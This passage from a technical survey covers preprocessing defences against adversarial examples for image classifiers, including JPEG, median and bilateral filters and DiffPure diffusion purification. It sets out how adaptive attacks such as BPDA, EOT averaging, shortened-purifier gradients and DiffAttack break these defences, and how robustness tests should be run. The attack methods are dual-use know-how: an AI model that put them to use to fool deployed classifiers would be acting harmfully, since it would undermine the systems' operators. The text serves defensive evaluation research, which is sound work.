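Later tests gave similar results. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that accuracy with JPEG and with BaRT, the barrage of random transformations, fell close to zero under adaptive PGD and AutoAttack on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, with changes of at most 4/255. *ARB4WM* (2026) tested filters on world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond and so help control a machine. JPEG and the median filter recovered the most performance against attackers unaware of the filter. But they lost more performance than added random noise did once the attacker computed gradients through them, probably because a fixed transformation is easy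 to model.

### What filters do against attackers with only queries

Defenders of filters can reply, as Liao and colleagues did, that few real attackers have white-box access, so these results may understate how useful filters are in practice. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, a later paper by Khalid and two colleagues, argues that attackers can rarely tamper with an image after the filter has processed it. With averaging filters in place, top-five accuracy under standard attacks rose from 10% to as much as 89%.

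Recent papers report similar results. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that turn an instruction into a position to click on a screenshot. JPEG compression at quality 75 or a mild blur cut the untargeted success rate from about 75% to below 21% on one model and from 73% to below 17% on another, and targeted success fell below 5% on both. *DP-TRAE* (2025) reports that images from SimBA, a query attack, succeeded only 2.7% to 20.3% of the time after five kinds of preprocessing. The attack apparently did not query the model through the preprocessing when it created those images.

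Hidden preprocessing can help even against attackers who expect it. Magika, a model in a production malware detection system, reads only certain stretches of bytes from each file. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a deployed model that reads from secret positions, which made attacks much harder to transfer from the public model. The tests included an attacker who knew the general method of choosing bytes but not the exact positions.

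These results support only the claim that a filter can stop perturbations prepared elsewhere, and can do so with little computation. If the operator gives strangers no useful answers, such perturbations may be most of what the system faces.

The reply is weaker evidence about attackers who can query the system. An attacker who can't reach the image behind the filter can still take the filter into account, and the argument about access tends to conflate these two abilities. NATTACK, for example, broke HGD using only queries. In Athalye and Carlini's experience, schemes that fail against white-box attacks also tend to fail against black-box ones.

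Attackers who don't query the target system can also prepare for its preprocessing. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) built perturbations through varied image transformations, much as expectation over transformation (EOT) does. At about the same noise level, these perturbations transferred better than those from the standard versions of the same attacks to systems with different face detectors.

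Little is known about how many extra queries a filter forces a well-designed query attack to make. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) calls adaptive attacks in black-box settings largely underexplored and notes that researchers often neglect their query efficiency. Athalye and colleagues insist that a defence has gained no robustness if it only makes the attacker compute for ten seconds instead of one. That seems right when the attacker has a private copy of the model, but it is less convincing when a service limits queries, because needing ten times as many may be enough to prevent the attack. A defender who relies on this should measure the increase using an attack designed with knowledge of the filter.

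### Attack the whole system, and check the attack

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen of them and, using known tools, reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below what had been claimed. A tester therefore has to check that the attack works, as well as include the filter in it.

ME-Net is the most useful example for filters. It removes random pixels, rebuilds the picture from the rest and trains the classifier on the rebuilt pictures. Its original evaluation used BPDA but didn't average over the random draws. The same attack, repeated on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, left 35% accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random masks at each step, accuracy fell to 15%.

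Where an attack does its averaging also matters. Another defence mixes each input with random other images before classifying it. Its accuracy was 63.4% against attackers unaware of the defence and about 57% in the designers' adaptive test, which averaged several finished perturbations. The average of perturbations that fail usually fails too. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed each gradient through the complete mixing step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

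They treat it as a warning sign when an adaptive attack does hardly better than one designed without knowledge of the defense. By that standard, the BPDA test by Gupta and colleagues is a reason to look for a better attack, because it barely lowered their detector's score.

A sound test also runs query attacks alongside gradient attacks. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so a gradient attack that does worse than a query attack must be faulty. For a filter against evolved noise, GenAttack and NATTACK are obvious choices, since both search with the filter in place. Tramèr and colleagues found cases where such searches handled a hard-to-optimize loss better than gradients did.

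The results should then be combined image by image. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 6 out of ten, and another fools it on images 5 to 10. Accuracy is 40% under each attack alone, but at least one attack succeeds on every image, so the robust accuracy is zero. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting this combined figure.

An attack's default settings can also make a target look safer than it is. Attacks that transfer perturbations from one network to another often resize the image at random during the search. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) shows that this resizing can weaken attacks built on robust networks.

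### Raise the budget until the defence must fail

A tester can check an attack by allowing it changes so large that no defence could survive them. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each by 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A deterministic system gives all these grey pictures the same label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy can't exceed about 10%. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack has missed changes that would have fooled the system.

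In *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche describe a detector that sends suspicious images through BM3D, a filter that compares and smooths similar patches. They report more than 86% accuracy on MNIST after 1,000 steps of BPDA at a budget of 0.5. They present this as a strength, but it is much better evidence that the attack was stuck.

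That also casts doubt on their CIFAR-10 figure of 69.6%. They used the identity as the stand-in, which is risky for a filter that smooths. They also don't describe an attack that tries to get past the detector, even though an image that gets past it reaches the classifier unfiltered.

Their CIFAR-10 accuracy fell only from 71.2% to 69.6% when the attack went from 7 steps to 1,000. A flat curve like this normally suggests that the attack has found all it can, but a stuck attack produces one too. The tester should therefore raise the number of steps or queries until the success rate stops rising, and raise the size of the change until the success rate reaches 100%.

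Athalye and colleagues list further signs of a faulty gradient attack: a single large step beats many small ones, a query attack beats a white-box one, or random sampling finds errors where the gradient attack finds none. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that this list doesn't cover every case, so a defence can show none of these signs and still score well only because its gradients are bad. Many researchers had treated the absence of these signs as proof that the gradients were fine.

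### Random filters, clean images and unfamiliar noise

One classification per attacked image isn't enough to test a random filter. Athalye and Carlini counted an attack on pixel deflection as successful only if the target label appeared nine times out of ten. Unattacked images also need repeated tests. One randomised classifier in the study by Tramèr and colleagues got clean test images wrong 5% to 10% of the time on repeated tries, so an attacker could resubmit an unaltered picture until the classifier got it wrong. *SoK* (2025), which gives guidelines for the related field of backdoor defences, recommends reporting averages and standard deviations over several runs, as well as running time and behaviour when nobody attacks.

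A filter's effect on clean accuracy can change whether it is worth using. In *MissClick*, JPEG compression lowered one model's accuracy on clean screenshots from 84.2% to 79.3%, and the other's by less than one percentage point. The paper also states that its filter results hold only for attackers who ignore the filter. Many earlier defences overclaimed because they left out this caveat.

A test should measure the filter's effect separately from the effect of anything used with it, such as a change in training. ME-Net's classifier kept at least 10% accuracy even without the filter, so some of the benefit came from training on rebuilt pictures. Adding a filter to adversarial training can even weaken the defence. ME-Net with adversarial training reached 32% accuracy, while adversarial training alone gives more than 40% on the same kind of network. This is probably because the attack used in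 training couldn't get through the filter properly, so the network was trained on weak attacks.

A trained denoiser should also be tested on kinds of perturbation that it didn't see in training. For a denoiser trained on GenAttack's fine speckle, these include at least the coarse-grid version, single specks, solid patches and gradient noise, each at several strengths and each generated by attacking the denoiser and classifier together. No fixed program can do all of this testing. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and concluded that somebody has to fit the attack to each defence by hand.

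Passing such a test still wouldn't prove a filter safe, because the tester tries only some of the attacks the filter would have to withstand. But few defences of any kind pass. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) counts adversarial training among those that still hold up, but notes that it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on clean images. *Position* (2025) attributes part of the slow progress on small perturbations to evaluations that weren't rigorous.

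## Filters that add noise before they clean

A trained denoiser has to remove noise that the attacker chose, which may be unlike anything in its training data. A defender can avoid part of this problem by first adding random noise of a known kind and strength to every input, enough to make the attacker's noise small by comparison. The filter then removes both together. Its denoising network trains only on the defender's noise, so it needs no examples of attacks.

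Dense evolved noise looks easy to remove. If its changes are spread evenly between −8 and +8 brightness steps, their typical size is about 4.6 steps. The purifier described below adds independent noise of about 43 steps, and the attacker's noise raises the total only to 43.2. A network that removes bell-shaped noise of 43 steps should therefore remove most of the attacker's noise too. A white pixel on a grey area is harder to remove. It may differ from its surroundings by 155 steps in all three colours, which random noise of 43 steps almost never produces, so the network would probably keep it as part of the picture.

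### Halfway to noise and back

A diffusion model is a network that generates images from pure noise. In training it receives clean images with different amounts of bell-shaped noise and learns to estimate that noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned such a model into a filter called DiffPure, which takes an image only part of the way to noise and then brings it back. Time t runs from 0, a clean image, to 1, pure noise. DiffPure jumps to a chosen time t* in one step:

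x(t*) = √α · (x + d) + √(1 − α) · u

Here x + d is the attacked image, u is a list of random numbers from a standard bell curve, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows:

α = exp(−∫ β(s) ds), with s running from 0 to t*

The function β sets how fast noise is added. With the usual schedule, β(s) = 0.1 + 19.9s, a t* of 0.1 gives α ≈ 0.90. The filter then multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. These models normally store pixel values between −1 and 1, so that is about 43 of the 255 brightness steps.

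The way back takes many small steps. At each one, the network computes s(x, t), the direction in which images at that noise level become more probable. The program moves the image that way and adds a little fresh noise:

x ← x + ½ β(t) Δ · [x + 2 s(x, t)] + √(β(t) Δ) · u

With Δ = 0.001, the return from t* = 0.1 takes 100 steps. The classifier then labels the result as usual. Because the filter uses random numbers, two runs on the same picture produce slightly different images.

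### How much noise to add

The choice of t* can be worked through in a case that Nie and colleagues solve exactly to check their gradients. Suppose some feature of clean images follows a bell curve with variance v. From their solution, the share of a perturbation that survives a perfect purifier is, on average,

vα / (1 − α + vα)

| Variance of the feature in clean images | t* = 0.05 | t* = 0.1 | t* = 0.3 |
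|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 97% | 90% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 46% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 8% | under 1% |

The same percentages apply to the photograph. If a feature survives at 8%, the purifier discards 92% of what was distinctive about it in this image and replaces it with something typical. More noise therefore erases more of both the perturbation and the content, and no noise level separates a perturbation from content that varies just as much.

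Photographs don't follow the bell curves that the calculation assumes, but it still suggests which attacks should be hard to purify. Broad patterns of light and shade vary much more between photographs than fine grain does, so GenAttack's fine speckle should mostly disappear at t* = 0.1, and its coarse-grid version should survive better.

Nie and colleagues prove that diffusion brings the distribution of attacked images steadily closer to that of clean ones, but the two can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose an attacker changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps, up or down. Someone who knew the pattern of signs could flip the changes to point the same way and average them. Averaging would shrink the added noise to about 0.8 steps but leave the attacker's change at 8. So the noise hides the perturbation in any single pixel, but a network that responds to the whole pattern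 may still detect it.

Their second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound is the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. At t* = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, one of these terms alone is more than seven times the L2 size of the largest perturbation allowed at 8/255. The theorem gives a reason to keep t* small, but it can't show that purifying helps, because the bound is never smaller than the perturbation itself.

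"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" uses experiments to set t*, which controls how much noise the filter adds. Accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t* grew, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The paper's main CIFAR-10 tests use t* = 0.1 for L∞ attacks and 0.075 for L2 attacks, and its ImageNet tests use 0.15.

### The first results and the gradients behind them

DiffPure's first results were better than those of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8/255, against 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data. Its accuracy was 89.02% on clean images and 89.58% when Nie and colleagues built the perturbations against the classifier without the filter, so an attacker unaware of the filter did not lower accuracy.

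Another comparison tested protection against attacks not seen in training. A ResNet-50 trained on L∞ perturbations kept 49.0% accuracy under an L∞ attack, but 19.2% under an L2 attack and 4.8% under one that shifts pixels slightly. An ordinary ResNet-50 with DiffPure in front of it kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% under the same three attacks.

All the results against adaptive attacks depended on how well the attack could compute gradients through 100 passes of a large network. Ordinary software stores the intermediate results of every pass, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to reconstruct those results as needed. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice the reconstruction adds numerical error.

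Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, avoided the reconstruction. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they computed gradients through a short version of the purifier that fitted in memory and tested the resulting images on the full one. These are the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Attack | How it gets its gradient | Accuracy left |
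|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | Stand-in for the purifier | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| AutoAttack | Short version of the purifier | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | Short version of the purifier | 46.84% |

The two PGD rows differ only in the gradient, which accounts for the 27.5-point gap between them. The choice of attack mattered too, since AutoAttack did much less damage than plain PGD averaged over 20 random draws.

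An experiment in the original paper had already hinted at the problem. When Nie and colleagues left out the fresh noise on the way back, accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier, but it could equally mean that the attack worked properly only on the less random version. *ADBM* (2024) supports the second reading. Under a stronger adaptive attack, the gap was less than five points, down from 31. DiffPure kept 45.83% accuracy with its random return steps and 41.21% with DDIM, a faster sampler that usually adds no fresh noise.

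### Later attacks and newer purifiers

Gradients can vanish or explode when they are backpropagated through so many layers. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) therefore adds a second goal besides causing a wrong label. The image passes through each noise level twice, once as noise is added up to t* and once as it is removed. The attack rewards perturbations that make these two versions differ at many noise levels, so useful gradients also arise in the middle of the process. To save memory, it stores only the intermediate images and recomputes one step at a time during backpropagation.

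Kang and colleagues report that DiffAttack lowers robust accuracy by more than 20 points on CIFAR-10 compared with the best earlier attacks, and by more than 10 on ImageNet at 4/255. Better gradients and a better objective both contributed to the reduction. A 20-point drop from DiffPure's original 71% would end close to Lee and Kim's result. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) still quotes 45.83% as the comparable estimate and calls the earlier gains overestimated.

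Guided purifiers, which try to preserve content by pulling the image back towards the input at each denoising step, did worse. One of them, GDMP, kept 75.59% accuracy in a BPDA test. Lee and Kim reduced that to 24.06% using gradients from a shortened version of the purification process, and to 6.88% when the guidance used structural similarity. The same purifier kept 38.44% without guidance. This makes sense because the guiding input contains the perturbation. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) nevertheless describes effective guidance as the focus of current research and says that basic evaluations of guided methods are lacking.

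Lee and Kim also built their own purifier, which runs the whole process eight times, with little noise at first and more in the last rounds. It averages ten such runs. The table compares it with DiffPure and with the best adversarially trained network in each of their comparisons:

| Dataset and budget | DiffPure | Lee and Kim's purifier | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.84% | 55.82% | 66.01% |
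| SVHN, 8/255 | 34.30% | 49.65% | 60.90% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 38.71% | 42.15% | 39.11% |

Purification leads only on ImageNet, where the attack on the purifiers ran for 20 steps instead of 200. More steps might lower both purifiers' figures. Researchers continue to vary the amount of noise, and *NADD* (2026) builds its purifier around amplifying it. By the calculation above, stronger noise should remove more of the perturbation, but also more of the image's content.

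### What repeated attempts could add

Lee and Kim averaged accuracy over five runs in both tests, so repeated attempts don't explain the fall from 74% to 47%. An attacker who can resubmit the same image needs only one error, and an average doesn't show how often resubmitting would produce one.

Suppose every attacked image had the same 53% chance of being mislabelled on each submission. After ten submissions, fewer than one image in a thousand would have been labelled correctly every time. If instead the same 53% of images, and no others, were mislabelled on every submission, accuracy would stay at 47% however often the attacker tried. The actual figure is presumably somewhere between these two, and to find it a tester would have to report how many images are labelled correctly on all of a stated number of submissions. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* notes that researchers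 still disagree about how such tests should treat randomness.

Purification can also make a classifier mislabel clean images by chance. When Lee and Kim doubled DiffPure's usual noise time on CIFAR-10, combining 40 purification runs per image raised clean accuracy by 8.17 points, while robust accuracy stayed about the same. A single run must therefore have mislabelled many clean images that the combined runs got right.

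### Noise against filaments, filters against distant regions

Stalder and colleagues replace the large diffusion model with a much simpler preprocessor, which adds Gaussian noise to each pixel value and then applies a bilateral filter ten or more times. The noise has a variance of 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a standard deviation of about 46 brightness steps, close to what DiffPure adds. Unlike DiffPure, the preprocessor also runs during training, so the defender can't simply put it in front of a classifier that is already trained.

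Stalder and colleagues give a geometric argument for combining the two steps. The images within the attacker's budget r form a ball centred on the clean image. Parts of this ball contain adversarial points, which the classifier gets wrong and a person would get right. They hold the total volume of these points fixed and ask what shape the adversarial regions would need to get past each defence.

An ideal filter shrinks every perturbation of the clean image, say to 60% of its size. With r = 1, the attacker can then reach only points within 0.6 of the centre, so adversarial regions near the surface of the ball are harmless. The attacker may still be able to reach a thin adversarial filament that runs inwards from the surface. If the filament is 0.5 long, its tip lies 0.5 from the centre, and the attacker reaches it with a perturbation of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. In general, if the filter leaves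 a share λ of each perturbation, the filament must be at least (1 − λ)r long for the attacker to reach it.

Noise moves the attacked image in a random direction. Almost any move takes it out of a thin filament of adversarial points, but may not take it out of a large, round region. Noise therefore works best against filaments, which defeat the filter, while the filter works best against round regions near the surface. To beat both, the adversarial points would have to form a region that is both thick and close to the original image, which takes more volume.

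The argument is a good motivation for the preprocessor but doesn't describe it very well. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, noise with a variance of 0.032 has an L2 length of about 9.9, while the largest perturbation at 8/255 has a length of only 1.7. The noise therefore moves the image far outside the ball, where the argument doesn't apply, and the classifier still works mainly because it was trained on noisy images. The formula for the attack's chance of success also treats the length of the noise as a single normally distributed number. In so many dimensions that length hardly varies, so the published upper limit is too low for large regions.

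### The ablation on CIFAR-10

To separate the two effects, Stalder and colleagues trained a small standard network with each part of the preprocessor and with both:

| Preparation | Clean images | L∞ attack | L∞ attack with EOT | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% |
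| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 54.1% |

Under the plain L∞ attack, the filter alone gains less than one point and the noise alone about 25, while together they gain about 36. The combined gain also exceeds the sum of the separate gains in three of the other five tests. On clean images, the combination loses 6.6 points, less than the sum of the separate losses.

The extra gain from the combination may be specific to this setting. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet at 4/255, noise alone kept 38.2% and the combination kept 37.9%. Stalder and colleagues suspect that each part alone already achieved nearly all that was possible there.

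EOT roughly halves the combination's accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 36.5% to 18.9%. Even 18.9% may be too high, because the EOT attack averaged only two random draws per step, compared with 20 in the tests of DiffPure. A version with 50 filter passes kept 47.3% accuracy under the plain L∞ attack, close to the 48.1% of a quick form of adversarial training. Under EOT, its accuracy fell to 30.8%, while that of adversarial training fell to 40.3%.

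Noise can also help when the defender uses it only in training. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models light-sensitive cells that pass current to their neighbours, which smooths the image. The paper uses this smoothing as a fixed filter in front of three networks. Under PGD, a ResNet-50 kept 47.52% accuracy with the filter, and 83.09% after also training on images with added black and white specks.

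That second figure needs to be tested with a better attack before anyone relies on it. The same network kept only 75.71% under single-step FGSM, and Athalye and colleagues list this kind of result as a sign of a faulty gradient attack. Yue and colleagues also report that the filter loses its advantages if gradients can pass through it during training, which they say gives attacks an opening. The robustness may therefore depend on attackers not using a gradient that they could compute.

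### Combining filters with adversarial training

Lee and Kim found that adding a purifier to an adversarially trained classifier made it less accurate under attack. Nie and colleagues had found that the combination did better than either part alone, but they relied on the adjoint gradients, and Lee and Kim used a stronger attack. One network's accuracy fell from 69.03% without a purifier to 58.24% with one at the usual noise level and 52.97% with twice the noise time. A second network's accuracy fell less, from 55.32% to 54.02% and then 51.52%.

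These classifiers had learned to resist perturbations on ordinary images, and the purifier gave them something else. Stalder and colleagues instead ran adversarial training with the preprocessor in place. Their networks trained partly on images from a diffusion model, which supplied extra data and played no part in the filtering. All the attacks were limited to 8/255:

| Network | Preprocessor | Clean images | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with EOT |
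|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (WRN-28-4) | No | 87.44% | 58.28% | – |
| Small | Yes | 86.32% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| Medium (WRN-28-10), long training | No | 90.12% | 64.40% | – |
| Medium, long training | Yes | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.90% |
| Large (WRN-82-12) | Yes | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |
| Best earlier network without postprocessing (WRN-94-16) | No | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |

Without the preprocessor the networks aren't random, so averaging over draws wouldn't change their results. For the small network, the preprocessor seems to gain nine points under ordinary AutoAttack but only four with EOT. More than half of the apparent gain arose because the ordinary attack followed the gradient of one random draw at a time. The remaining four points are better evidence of protection, though a stronger attack could reduce them too. Nie and colleagues point out that AutoAttack's version for random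 defences contains only two gradient attacks, and that the standard version was sometimes more effective against DiffPure.

The gap is smaller for the large network, at 1.3 points. Under ordinary AutoAttack, this network beats the WRN-94-16, the best earlier network without postprocessing (adjustments made after training), by 0.6 points, but with EOT it falls 0.7 points behind. It is also 3.6 points worse on clean images. Its clearest advantage is that it took about 35% as much computation to train.

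Stalder and colleagues also wrote an adaptive attack, TABPDA, which skips the noise and applies only the bilateral filter to images. At the standard budgets, the preprocessor added at least 5.5 points under every attack in this comparison, including TABPDA. At larger budgets, this gain grew under the other attacks but not under TABPDA, and the team suspects that the filter hid useful gradients from those other attacks.

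TABPDA relies on the claim that filtering the noiseless image gives the average output of the whole preprocessor, since the noise averages to zero. This would hold for a plain blur, but a bilateral filter weights each neighbour by its similarity in brightness. On a flat wall without noise, all neighbours get almost full weight. With noise of 46 steps, two neighbouring values typically differ by about 65 steps, and the filter's first setting gives a neighbour that different a weight of only about 4%. The attack therefore computes gradients for a filter that behaves quite differently from the deployed one. An attack that averages gradients over many noisy copies might do better.

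### Query attacks and the cost of each image

DiffPure was tested against one query attack, Square Attack, which keeps a random change if the scores improve and so resembles an evolutionary attack with a single candidate. Under this attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.33% without a purifier and 85.42% with DiffPure, and accuracy on ImageNet was 9.25% without and 62.88% with it. Lee and Kim measured 89.38% for their own purifier on CIFAR-10, less than one point below its accuracy on clean images.

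Nie and colleagues took these high figures as evidence that their gradients were sound, because a query attack that beats a gradient attack would reveal a problem. Lee and Kim's better gradients show that this check proved little. Random scores can mislead Square Attack as much as they mislead a gradient attack, since the standard version judges each change by a single query. GenAttack with repeated queries, or NATTACK with its 300 candidates per step, would be a harder test, but neither Nie and colleagues nor Stalder and colleagues report results for either attack.

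The two kinds of filter differ enormously in running cost:

| Filter | Added cost for one image |
|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, t* = 0.1 | 10.56 seconds instead of 0.055 (about 190 times as long) |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, t* = 0.15 | 17.14 seconds instead of 0.062 (about 276 times as long) |
| Noise and 50 bilateral passes, small network | About 1% more operations |
| Noise and 100 bilateral passes, large network | Less than 0.1% more operations |

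The DiffPure times are for a single image on an NVIDIA V100, a graphics processor from 2017, and newer hardware would shorten them. Nie and colleagues call DiffPure unsuitable for real-time tasks. Using fewer return steps saves a lot of time. In *ADBM*'s tests, cutting DDIM from 100 steps to 10 lowered clean accuracy from 93.50% to 92.18% and robust accuracy only from 41.21% to 41.02%. Lee and Kim's purifier instead uses 470 steps in each of its ten runs, which would take about eight minutes per image at DiffPure's speed.

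A slow purifier also slows down an attacker who has to query it. At 10.56 seconds per answer, the median of 804 queries that GenAttack needs on an undefended CIFAR-10 network would take almost two and a half hours, or about three days if each query is sent 32 times. Sending many queries at once would shorten the attack, and an operator who sped up the purifier by switching to ten return steps would also make the attack roughly ten times faster.
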